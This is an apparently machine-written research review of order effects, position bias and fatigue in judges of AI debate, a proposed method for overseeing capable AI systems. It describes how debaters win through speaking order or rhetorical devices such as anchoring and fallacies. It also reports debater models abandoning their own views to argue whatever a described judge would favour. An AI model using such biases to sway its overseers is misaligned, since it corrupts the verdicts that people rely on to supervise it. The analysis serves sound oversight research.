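# Order effects and judge fatigue when a human decides between competing AI advisors

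## What the overseer does, and the ways order and fatigue can change the verdict

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. The judge has to recognise the better argument but does not have to know the answer. OpenAI's shorter post accompanying the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

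The method assumes that the verdict depends on the arguments, but the verdict might also depend on the order in which the judge sees them and on how many cases the judge has already decided that day.

### How a debate runs

Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base the method on the empirical claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

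Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One advisor, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge deciding at this point would pick Bob. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. These reversals are fine so far, because each reply told the judge something new. But Irving and colleagues write that if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, the method is not working. They suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion at several points during the debate.

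The judge's verdicts also serve as the reward in training. The two agents can be copies of one model playing against itself, and each verdict pushes that model towards the kind of argument that won. Human time is limited, so Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) has since applied self-play to language models, which had to argue for the right answer exactly half of the time.

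Suppose judges lean slightly towards the side they heard last. If the speaking order is random, this mostly adds noise to the reward, and training needs more debates to reach the same result. If the order is correlated with the kind of answer, for example because the system defending the cautious answer always opens, the reward favours one kind of answer and the trained model drifts towards it. A model trained to predict verdicts could also learn the lean if it sees the transcripts in speaking order, and repeat it in thousands of debates that no person reads.

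### Order within a case and order across cases

Order within a case means which side's argument the judge sees first and which last when deciding one question. Order across cases means where that question falls in the series the judge decides in a session.

Human judges of AI debates face both order effects and fatigue. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true while two AI advisors argued for and against. In each of three rounds, debater A went first, debater B second and the judge third. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates at about 11 minutes each, so they typically spent more than an hour and a half on debates, plus several sessions with a single advisor. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. We can't tell from that overall figure whether going second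 helped debater B, or whether people judged their eighth debate less carefully than their first.

The two effects to look for within a case are primacy, where information has more influence because it comes first, and recency, where it has more influence because it comes last. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives a well-known example of primacy: people tend to think better of someone when they hear about the person's good traits before the bad ones than when the order is reversed. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that early information can narrow attention and affect how people interpret what follows. It also mentions an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, and that verdict affected their final one.

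Fatigue is one way the order of cases can affect verdicts. Decision fatigue is the proposed decline in effort or quality as a person makes more decisions without rest. One possible explanation is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Judges might get worse over a long session through boredom or hurry even if no such resource exists, so evidence against ego depletion does not by itself rule out decision fatigue.

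It is unclear how fatigue would affect a choice between two advisors. A tired parole board might fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner in prison, but a debate judge has to name one of two sides, and usually neither is the status quo. Fatigue could still make the verdicts less accurate. It could also make the judge rely more on a shortcut, such as trusting whoever spoke last, and speaking order would then have a larger effect on cases judged late in the session.

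Evidence from outside AI also covers both order within a case and order across cases. Studies of trials cover the first, because jurors hear the prosecution and the defence on a single question. Studies of parole boards cover the second, and the best known is an Israeli study of rulings over the working day. Grant panels and contests also involve a series of decisions, but the applicants or performers are rivals, so a late slot is late both in the judge's day and in the order of competitors. If scores drift over the series, the judge may be getting tired, or may still have been settling on a standard when the first competitor appeared.

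### Bias in the judge and advantage in the format

The side that speaks last may win more often even if the judge is perfectly fair, because the opponent can no longer reply. This is called last-mover advantage. In a debate of two statements, the opening speaker can win only with a statement that survives every possible reply, while the closing speaker needs just one reply that works. Position bias, by contrast, is a fault in the judge, who tends to favour an argument because of its position even when the content is the same.

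An experiment by Irving and colleagues incidentally isolates the part of the order effect that comes from the debate format rather than the judge. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit. One identified the digit honestly, and the other falsely claimed it was a different one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in total, to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier received all six pixels together as one image, with no information about their order, so it could not have a position bias. Even so, the honest agent won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest agent won 67.4% of the time moving first and 81.5% moving second. Irving and colleagues' explanation is that the second player can use any winning strategy of the first player by ignoring the previous move.

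In a sequential debate, the last speaker can respond to everything the opponent has written, and a recency effect would also favor the side the judge read last. A higher win rate for the last speaker therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge is biased. To detect position bias, a researcher has to keep both texts the same and swap the order in which the judge reads them. Having both sides write each round at the same time removes the last-mover advantage within that round, but the judge still has to read one side first.

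### The belief-adjustment model

Under the ordinary rules of probability, a hypothesis is equally likely whether evidence A comes before or after evidence B, but people's judgments often depend on the order. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 315 physicians who estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. The starting estimate was 0.67. Physicians who saw the history and physical examination first went up to 0.78, then down to 0.51 after seeing the laboratory tests. Those who saw the laboratory tests first went down to 0.44, then up to 0.59. Each item changed the estimate more when it came last than when it came first.

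Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, offers an account of how such differences arise. A person holds a current belief, somewhere between 0 and 1, and adjusts it for each new item:

new belief = old belief + weight × new evidence

Evidence is scored from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Its weight grows with how far the belief can still move in the direction of the evidence. For favourable evidence, the weight is the person's sensitivity multiplied by (1 − old belief), and for unfavourable evidence, it is the sensitivity multiplied by the old belief. The larger the current belief, therefore, the greater the impact of the same piece of contrary evidence, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues note in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

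Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 starts at 0.5, undecided about whether an answer is right. The judge reads one strong argument for the answer (+1) and one equally strong argument against it (−1).

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 |

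This is a recency effect large enough that the judge rejects the answer in one order and accepts it in the other. The first argument moves the judge's belief away from the middle, which leaves the opposing argument more room to move it back.

To find the size of the gap, we multiply each argument's strength by the judge's sensitivity to it, then multiply the two results. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the difference between 0.625 and 0.375. The starting belief does not affect the gap. Two arguments on the same side produce no gap, because each one closes half of the remaining distance to certainty whichever comes first.

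Under this model, debate looks prone to order effects because the arguments conflict by design. If training makes both debaters more persuasive, the gap between the two orders widens. Extra rounds do not narrow it if the judge's sensitivity stays constant. If each side brings a fresh argument of full strength in each of three rounds, the judge above ends at about 0.34 when the answer's opponent speaks last and at about 0.66 when its supporter does. The judge's view would keep swinging with every statement. Irving and colleagues warn about this failure to converge, which here results from how the judge updates.

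Experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer gave 291 undergraduates short criminal cases and asked them to estimate the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side and after both. When both sides had strong evidence, the final estimate averaged 0.54 if the defence came last and 0.69 if the prosecution did. The other three combinations of weak and strong evidence gave gaps of roughly 0.10, also in favour of the side heard last. Busemeyer and colleagues then fitted a version of the model that averages new evidence with the old belief. When both sides had strong evidence, it produced a gap of 0.32, compared with the students' 0.15.

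Practice and instruction do not seem to remove the effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items differed more in strength, and it persisted in people trained for the task. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students decide whether an approaching aircraft was friendly or hostile from two clues that arrived one at a time. After 50 rounds with feedback, the students' ratings still followed the later clue when the clues conflicted. Their choices during those rounds showed a statistically significant order effect for only one of the two conflicting combinations. A debate judge chooses rather than rates, so the weaker result for choices is the closer match.

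Recency is not universal, and Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy in some conditions. It does so when a person judges only once, at the end. They may form an impression from the first item and then make a single adjustment for everything else, which gives the first item more weight. The model also predicts primacy in a long series of items, because people become less sensitive to new evidence as it accumulates, so later items hardly change their beliefs.

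A debate judge usually gives one verdict, at the end, but Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even then if the material is complex. People who find it hard to hold everything in mind tend to update as they read, even if nobody has asked them to, and this leads to recency. Rahman and colleagues' judges also put questions to the debaters in every round, which gave them a reason to form a view as the debate went on. Irving and colleagues propose checking for convergence by asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. This puts the judge into the step-by-step mode in which recency is most likely, so the check may cause some of the changes in opinion that it is meant to measure.

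## Human judges of AI debates: the detective-story experiment

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts a recency effect when a judge works through complex, conflicting arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite. People who judged short AI debates about detective stories picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Chance is 50%, so on these figures speaking order could determine whether a debate helps or misleads the judge.

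It is less clear that order caused the difference. There were only four stories, and in each the first speaker always accused the same suspect. Participants who saw the correct accusation first were therefore reading different stories from those who saw it second.

### What the participants read and did

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a debater could win votes through rhetorical style, so they needed questions with known answers. They took four short mysteries from a collection of puzzles, one about a missing quarterback and the others about the theft of a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Participants saw the debate but never the story, so they depended on the debaters for the facts.

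Each debate had six turns, with side A always speaking before side B. Each side first described the case, choosing facts that helped it but accusing nobody. Each then made its accusation, and then rebutted the other's. Debaters had instructions to answer a fixed summary of the opponent's claim and not to use the opponent's actual wording, so side B could not tailor its reply to what side A had just written. Any advantage side B gained from speaking last should therefore have been small.

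Liu and colleagues made 17 versions of the debate for each story, 68 in all. One version was plain, and in each of the other 16, one side used one of four devices: returning repeatedly to a fact from its own opening (anchoring), arguing from a logical fallacy, stating ordinary facts in technical language, or lengthening its argument with an extra supporting reason. Each device appeared in four versions, two for side A and two for side B. The researchers tested the altered debates on six language models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if the device switched at least one model's verdict to the side using it and switched none away from that side.

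Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged one practice debate and then one real one. They had to open the turns in order and wait for a timer, set at 600 words a minute, before moving on. The timers for a whole debate totaled between 61 and 83 seconds, which implies roughly 600 to 830 words. Earlier turns stayed open for rereading. Participants gave a single verdict at the end, and a correct one earned them 50 cents on top of a $4.50 fee. The researchers dropped two people who could not recall what the story was about and 29 who had read faster than 400 words a minute, leaving 369.

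On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. Anchoring, the device most like a deliberate attempt to exploit primacy, moved verdicts by 9.2 points, but with an interval from −2.4 to 20.4. The combined result is fairly secure because both sides of every story used each device in turn, so differences in how guilty the suspects looked can't explain it.

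The participants were poor judges overall, right about 52% of the time. The 107 who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, and people with experience judging debates did no better than others.

### One preference, three results

Liu and colleagues report that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first. Across all debates, accuracy was 63% among the 179 people who heard that side first and 41% among the 190 who heard it second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% of 32 people against 32% of 40. A side using one of the devices won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

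All three findings come from people's tendency to choose side A. About 61% of all participants chose it, as did 71% of those who read a plain debate. Whether side A was telling the truth made little difference in the plain debates, where it won 75% of the votes when it accused the culprit and 68% when it accused an innocent person.

The preference might come from side A speaking first. It might also come from side A's suspect looking more suspicious, since side A accused the same person in all 17 versions of a story. Depending on the story, that person was the quarterback's mother, a guest called Fiona, the second of four train porters, or a wrestler called Casey. The first two were guilty and the last two were innocent.

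Liu and colleagues write that "positional effects can be estimated without confounding" because side A accused the culprit in two stories and an innocent suspect in the other two. This balance does protect their main result, since a general lean towards the first speaker cannot be mistaken for a lean towards the truth or towards whichever side used a device. It does not protect the comparison of speaking orders. Readers of the quarterback and necklace debates are compared with readers of the briefcase and trophy debates, and nobody read the necklace debate with Fiona's accuser going second.

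### What the figures can and cannot separate

Call a story's ease the accuracy that people would reach on it if order had no influence. Suppose that speaking first adds some number of points to a side's chances and speaking second takes the same number away. Then:

ease of the quarterback and necklace stories + order effect = 63

ease of the briefcase and trophy stories − order effect = 41

The data give two equations for three unknowns, which are the ease of each pair of stories and the order effect. If both pairs are equally easy, each has an ease of 52 and the order effect is 11 points in each direction. If order has no effect, the eases are 63 and 41. A mild recency effect also fits, with eases of 68 and 36 and speaking first lowering a side's score by 5 points. All three accounts match the data exactly, and having more people read the same debates would not help distinguish them.

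The stories differed in ways unrelated to order. Liu and colleagues report accuracy on each story for the 242 participants whose written explanations they analysed. The table lists these figures alongside the verdicts of the six language models and the votes of website readers who had read the full story.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Participants who were right | Model verdicts that were right | Readers voting the culprit guilty | Readers voting the rival guilty |
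|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 72% | 51% | 82% | 34% |
| Necklace | First | 66% | 34% | 58% | 55% |
| Briefcase | Second | 29% | 56% | 66% | 48% |
| Trophy | Second | 51% | 71% | 88% | 25% |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the briefcase and trophy debates, as much as the reported order effect, even though both had the same speaking order. The briefcase debate seems to have given people little evidence to judge by. One participant saw no real evidence against either porter, felt some kinship with the reserved one, and wrongly judged him innocent.

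Liu and colleagues recognise this problem in another result. Participants who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but the researchers warn that such evidence came up mostly in the two stories that people found easier. Differences in story difficulty could also affect the results on speaking order.

### How much four stories can show

The reported confidence interval for the order effect runs from about 12 to 32 points, with a p-value below 0.001. Both figures treat the 369 participants as independent, but the ninety or so people who read about the same story were all exposed to whatever makes that story misleading. For a claim about debates in general, the effective sample size is therefore closer to four, the number of stories, than to 369. Another hundred readers would make the accuracy estimate for the briefcase debate more precise but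 would not show how a fifth story would turn out.

The culprit's accuser went first in two of the four stories, and those two had the highest accuracy. There are six ways to choose which two stories get that order. If the researchers chose among them at random and order had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance of this result. The chance of a result this extreme in either direction is one in three. With four stories split this way, no ranking could be more extreme, however many people read them.

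Treating each story as a single observation gives a similar result. Among participants who explained their verdicts, average accuracy was 69% for the two stories in which the culprit's accuser came first and 40% for the other two. The difference is 29 points, with a standard 95% interval from about −20 to +78.

### Signs that the effect may still be real

The website votes suggest that the stories alone did not produce the gap. Readers of the full text found the trophy mystery the easiest and split almost evenly on the necklace mystery, but participants in the experiment did better on the necklace (66%) than on the trophy (51%). A first-speaker advantage could explain the reversal, since the debater who accused the real culprit went first in the necklace debate and second in the trophy debate.

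A mystery that is easy to solve from the full story can be hard to solve from a summary. The trophy story requires reasoning by elimination. Police had searched the entire school, so the thief must have been someone who could leave. A debate built from a few selected clues may lose that chain of reasoning. The necklace story has one vivid clue, the marks of Fiona's heels in the carpet, which a debater can present directly to the judge. Of the 34 participants who explained their necklace verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only four of the other 16.

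The language models read the same dialogues as the participants but favored the other side, choosing side B in about 60% of their verdicts. If side A had simply had the stronger case, the models would probably have preferred it too. This is suggestive, but language models often have position biases of their own, and different arguments may persuade them.

Both comparisons make a real first-speaker advantage more plausible than the four stories alone would, but neither shows how large it is. The figure of 11 points in each direction depends on assuming that the two pairs of debates were equally easy, and only a rerun with the speakers reversed could test that.

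If the advantage is real, it may have arisen because Side A introduced the case to someone who knew nothing about it, so its choice of facts could shape how the judge understood everything afterwards. The debates were also short and participants judged only once, conditions under which Hogarth and Einhorn's model allows for primacy. Another possibility is that people who were unsure clicked the side labelled A. With accuracy so close to chance, many of them may have been guessing. The experiment cannot separate a preference for the first argument from a preference for the first label.

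### How other studies set the speaking order

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against a large order effect. Judges answered comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, while two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds, and software checked their quotations against the story. Debater A's text always came first on the page, but the researchers randomised the order of the answers separately for each transcript, so the true answer to any question could come first or second, unlike in the detective debates.

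Human judges were right 88% of the time in these debates. Khan and colleagues describe the judges' position bias as minimal, but also as similar to that of GPT-4-Turbo, their best model judge. The main test produced 953 human judgments across four formats, or about 240 per format. With half of those in each position and accuracy near 88%, chance alone could easily produce a gap in accuracy of up to 8 points between positions. An effect of a few points could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a gap of 22 points would have been hard to miss.

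The two studies may not conflict. Khan and colleagues' judges saw quotations that had been checked, and they went through a week of training with feedback and another week of screening. Liu and colleagues' participants had one practice debate and performed close to chance. Position may matter most when the judge has little else to go on. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues' human judges showed notably more position bias when they saw only the question and the two possible answers, with no debate. There was no first speaker in that condition, so the bias must have concerned where the answers appeared. If this explanation is right, order effects would be strongest on questions that a debate leaves in doubt, where an overseer most needs the verdict to depend on the arguments.

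*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of comprehension question, with people as the debaters in its main experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the two answers to debaters A and B, who wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns in that order, so B could benefit from last-mover advantage as well as from any position bias. The main results compare debate with a single advisor and do not show whether A or B won more often. Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people. Because the answers were assigned at random, any advantage for B would not systematically favor the true or the false answer, but order could still sway individual verdicts.

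Michael and colleagues also prevented differences in writing time from influencing the judge. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready.

Rahman and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed in their COVID-19 debates. Their main analysis splits the results by judges' prior beliefs and confidence, not by whether the true side spoke first, so it cannot show an order effect.

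### Early commitment

The first speaker could have an advantage if judges decide early and then give later arguments less weight. Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict only after all six turns, so their data do not show when people settled on a side. Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the project. None of the 16 who replied said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. People do not always notice when they have made up their minds, so the survey is weak evidence against early commitment.

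Michael and colleagues let judges stop the debate whenever they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. In debates between people, judges made about 24 mistakes. In 25% of these (roughly six), the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8% (roughly two), the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides, before the other debater could respond. Stopping after one round looks like early commitment, while stopping after a switch looks more like being swayed by the latest argument. The breakdown covers only mistakes, so it does not show how often judges stopped just as early and were right.

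Rahman and colleagues recorded what judges believed before the debate began. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence ended with the right one, compared with 50% at moderate confidence and 33% at high confidence. Strong initial views seem to have made judges less responsive to the arguments that followed. But these were opinions about a pandemic the judges had lived through, whereas a first speaker has only a minute or two to create an opinion where the judge had none.

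*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem outside debate. Participants who evaluated an AI system's answers and then did research online became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. This suggests that looking at more evidence does not reliably undo an initial leaning. The experiment did not vary which of two opposing arguments came first, so it only indirectly supports the idea that speaking first is an advantage.

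### Fatigue in these studies

Liu and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about fatigue, because each person judged a single debate after a short practice. The other studies are more relevant because their judges worked through many cases. Khan and colleagues gave each judge a batch of 47 questions in random order over four weeks. With a random order, hard questions should not cluster at the end, so a fall in accuracy would suggest a change in the judge rather than harder questions. But their results do not compare early cases with late ones, and the four-week period gives little indication of how long anyone worked without a break.

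Inattention did cause some errors. Khan and colleagues found that in 25% of the mistaken verdicts from debates, the judge had misread the exchange or missed key evidence. Michael and colleagues attributed 38% of the mistakes in their debates between people partly to the judge overlooking a clear argument from the honest side. Either fatigue or haste could cause such errors, and neither analysis records how many cases the judge had already decided that day.

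## Debate formats: speaking in turn, speaking at once and swapping the transcript

People who judged the detective debates favoured the side that spoke first. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), where a language model was the judge, second speakers won well over half the debates between most pairs of models. But these second speakers also had a last-mover advantage, and its size depends on the format.

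### What each debater can see

In each round of a sequential debate, debater A writes first and debater B reads A's new text before replying. In each round of a simultaneous debate, both debaters write from the transcript of earlier rounds, and neither sees the other's new text until both have finished.

| Round | Sequential: A has read | Sequential: B has read | Simultaneous: both have read |
|---|---|---|---|
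| 1 | Nothing | A's first text | Nothing |
| 2 | Both first texts | Both first texts and A's second | Both first texts |
| 3 | All four earlier texts | All four earlier texts and A's third | All four earlier texts |

In the sequential format, B can answer all three of A's texts, but A can answer only two of B's. In the simultaneous format, each side can answer two of the opponent's texts, and both closing texts go unanswered.

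Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates between models they called Alice and Bob, which wrote either in turn or at the same time. In both formats, Alice's text always came before Bob's in the transcript.

### Which transcripts a researcher can swap

Researchers can test for position bias with a simultaneous transcript by swapping the order of the texts within each round, leaving their wording unchanged. A's third text cannot refer to B's third text, so either can come first, as long as the rounds stay in order.

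In a sequential transcript, B may open by attacking a claim that A has just made. If the two texts switch places, the judge reads the rebuttal before the claim, and A then seems to ignore it. Carro and colleagues therefore reran each debate with the other model opening, which they call a "pseudo-swap", instead of swapping the transcripts. This lets both models go second, but it also produces new arguments, so a different verdict might reflect those arguments rather than the order.

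Khan and colleagues had each model judge decide every simultaneous debate twice, once with the transcript swapped. The swap changes three things at once: the side that had been Debater B becomes Debater A, its answer moves to the top of the list, and its text comes first in every round. If the verdict changes, the judge has responded to something other than the content, but that could be the reading order, the letter or the list of answers. Separating them would require another version that changes only which text comes first and keeps the labels and the list the same.

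Some model judges often changed their verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges Khan and colleagues compared, well above GPT-4-Turbo's. They also tried to get confidence estimates from GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual training to follow instructions, but it always chose answer A.

A confidence threshold would miss some of the verdicts that change when the transcript is swapped. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when a swap changed its verdict, but in what appears to be a quarter of those reversals, it was more than 98% confident.

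### What the last word is worth with a perfect judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, calculated the last-mover advantage for a judge with no bias at all. In their model, the question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. Each debater names an answer. They then take turns revealing facts about the world, a fixed number each. The facts are always true, but each debater chooses which ones to reveal. The judge updates correctly on every fact, without allowing for the debaters' selective choices, and ends with a belief between 0 and 1. A debater's payoff is:

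distance from the judge's belief to the opponent's answer − distance from the judge's belief to the debater's own answer

The debater with the higher answer reveals facts that raise the judge's belief, and the other reveals facts that lower it. Even when both play their best, the final belief can depend on who goes second. Suppose it ends at 0.8 when the debater raising it goes second, and at 0.3 when the debater lowering it does. The first number is never below the second, because whoever goes second can choose each fact after seeing the opponent's. If a coin toss decides the order, Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are those between these two numbers, all equally good.

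Suppose one debater defends 0.4 and the other defends 0.7. If the defender of 0.7 goes second, the judge ends at 0.8, which is 0.4 from the opponent's answer and 0.1 from the defender's own, so the defender's payoff is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the defender of 0.4 goes second, the judge ends at 0.3, and that debater's payoff is also 0.3. Either way, the second debater gains the distance between the two answers and the first loses the same amount. The second debater also wins the verdict, because the judge adopts the answer closer to the final belief.

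This result holds for any two answers between the limits. The second debater can always push the judge's belief to the limit on their own side, which is at or beyond their own answer. The belief is then closer to their answer than to the opponent's by the full distance between the two answers.

The advantage disappears when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then shifts the judge's belief, measured in log odds, by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters reveal their strongest facts, and the total shift is the same in either order. If a real judge's verdicts on such questions still depended on the order, position bias would be the more likely cause.

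At the other extreme, the last speaker decides the outcome. In Kovařík and Carey's example, the question is whether the number of features with the value 1 is odd or even. The judge expects nearly every feature to be 0, so each time a debater reveals a 1, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer. Whoever speaks last can choose whether to flip the judge's answer again. The belief-adjustment model produced similar swings because the judge gave too much weight to the latest argument, but here they happen even though the judge handles each fact correctly.

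### Reversing the order as a test of the debate

Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring the last-mover advantage because if reversing the order changes the payoff a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The unfairness itself does not worry them much, since a designer can randomise the order or have both sides move at once.

In the example, a debater does best with any answer from 0.3 to 0.8, and so has no incentive to choose the true one. The winning answer can be wrong by 0.25 if the truth is in the middle, at 0.55, and by more if the truth is anywhere else. A wide gap between the two orders therefore guarantees that a large error is possible.

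Swapping who goes first can expose a bad debate, but a small gap between the two verdicts does not guarantee that they are accurate. Suppose a claim is true only if four unlikely facts all hold, and each debater can reveal only three. All four do hold, but the honest debater runs out of turns before showing the last one, and the dishonest debater talks about something irrelevant. The judge ends up almost certain that the claim is false whoever goes first, so the gap is small even though both verdicts are badly wrong.

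The test is also harder to interpret with a real judge. Reversing the speakers changes both who speaks first and who has the last word, so position bias can affect the comparison. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might give the first speaker an advantage in realistic debates. If that advantage were as large as the benefit of the last word, the two would cancel, and the debate would pass the test despite both problems.

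### Second speakers in Carro and colleagues' debates

Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. They started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which all four debater models held to the same opinion when the wording changed. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each debater wrote three texts of up to about 200 words.

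The four models form six pairs. In the sequential format, each pair debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If speaking order had no effect, the second speaker would win about 145, and chance would rarely take the total past about 163, or 56%. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would produce.

The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because o3 won 76% of these debates, there may have been few close enough for the order to change the result.

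Carro and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the judge, but they also describe the second speaker's extra reply as an unjustified advantage, which is a different explanation. The design of the debates suggests a third.

### The first speaker also chose the side

In each sequential debate, the first speaker chose which side to defend and the second speaker took the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's own opinion. For example, one model valued duty above punishing wrongdoers, so the researchers described its judge as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own opinion and chose the side that the described judge would favor.

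The judge never received that description and was told to be analytical and objective. First speakers therefore often argued the side meant to suit a judge that didn't exist, which left second speakers with the side that matched the first speaker's own views. If Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to share the other models' moral views, second speakers often had the easier case.

In simultaneous debates, where both models argued both sides of every question, all four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own prior opinion. This could be because sincere arguments are better, or because the judge simply agreed with those opinions.

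Carro and colleagues argue that the assignment of sides cannot explain the imbalance, because each debater argued both sides and opened at least once. This accounts for differences between the models but not between the sides. When both models would choose the same side of a question, that side went first in both debates. The sides switched speaking order between debates only when the models would choose opposite sides.

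The judge's own opinions seem to have mattered a great deal. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, it picked the same side 86% of the time on average. Suppose it favours one side of each question in 86% of debates regardless of order, and that the first speaker is defending the other side in 60% of them. The second speaker then wins:

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.57

That is about 166 wins in 290, which would be statistically significant even with no order effect. The 60% is an assumption, but it shows that a small imbalance between the sides could produce such a result. To rule this out, the researchers would have to assign the sides at random or compare how second speakers did on each side separately.

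### How much is the last word and how much is the judge

If the choice of sides explains only part of the result, the rest would be a mixture of last-mover advantage and position bias. Simultaneous debates can separate the two because neither debater gets an extra reply, so any preference for the text in second place is position bias. For example, if second place won 54% of simultaneous debates and 62% of sequential ones, position bias would account for about 4 points of the 12-point advantage in sequential debates, and the extra reply for about 8.

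Carro and colleagues ran simultaneous debates with the same models, questions and judge, and swapped the order of the texts, but they do not report how often the second text won. Their results therefore do not show how much of the advantage comes from the format and how much from the judge.

Other experiments suggest that one more rebuttal would not sway a model judge much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a model judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates, and 75% of the time when each side had written its speeches without seeing the other's and so could not rebut them. One-round debates, which also leave no room for rebuttal, produced the same accuracy as two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

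On that evidence, position bias or the choice of sides looks more likely than having the last word to be the main cause of the second speakers' success. However, the evidence is only indirect. Both sides had the same number of rebuttals in these experiments, so the effects of the rebuttals could have cancelled out, but the effect of an extra rebuttal for one side might not. The questions also had correct answers, and the debaters could often quote a text. A moral dilemma has no passage to check, and an unanswered objection may count for more.

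### Position bias across nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks than earlier researchers had, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results mainly show how model judges behaved in 2024.

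The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the judge chose the first answer and 2 if the judge chose the second. The correct answer came first half the time, so an unbiased judge should average about 1.5. The judges' averages often differed from 1.5, and by more in debates than when a single advisor argued for one answer or when the judge answered without help.

When Kenton and colleagues ran every question in both orders, the variance in the position of the chosen answer fell, but the average position did not change. A judge who leans towards the first answer will do so in both orders, so the second run makes the estimate steadier without removing the lean. Average accuracy did not change significantly either, and the researchers concluded that randomising the position is enough. Their second run was not a swap in Khan and colleagues' sense, because the debaters wrote new arguments for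 the reverse order.

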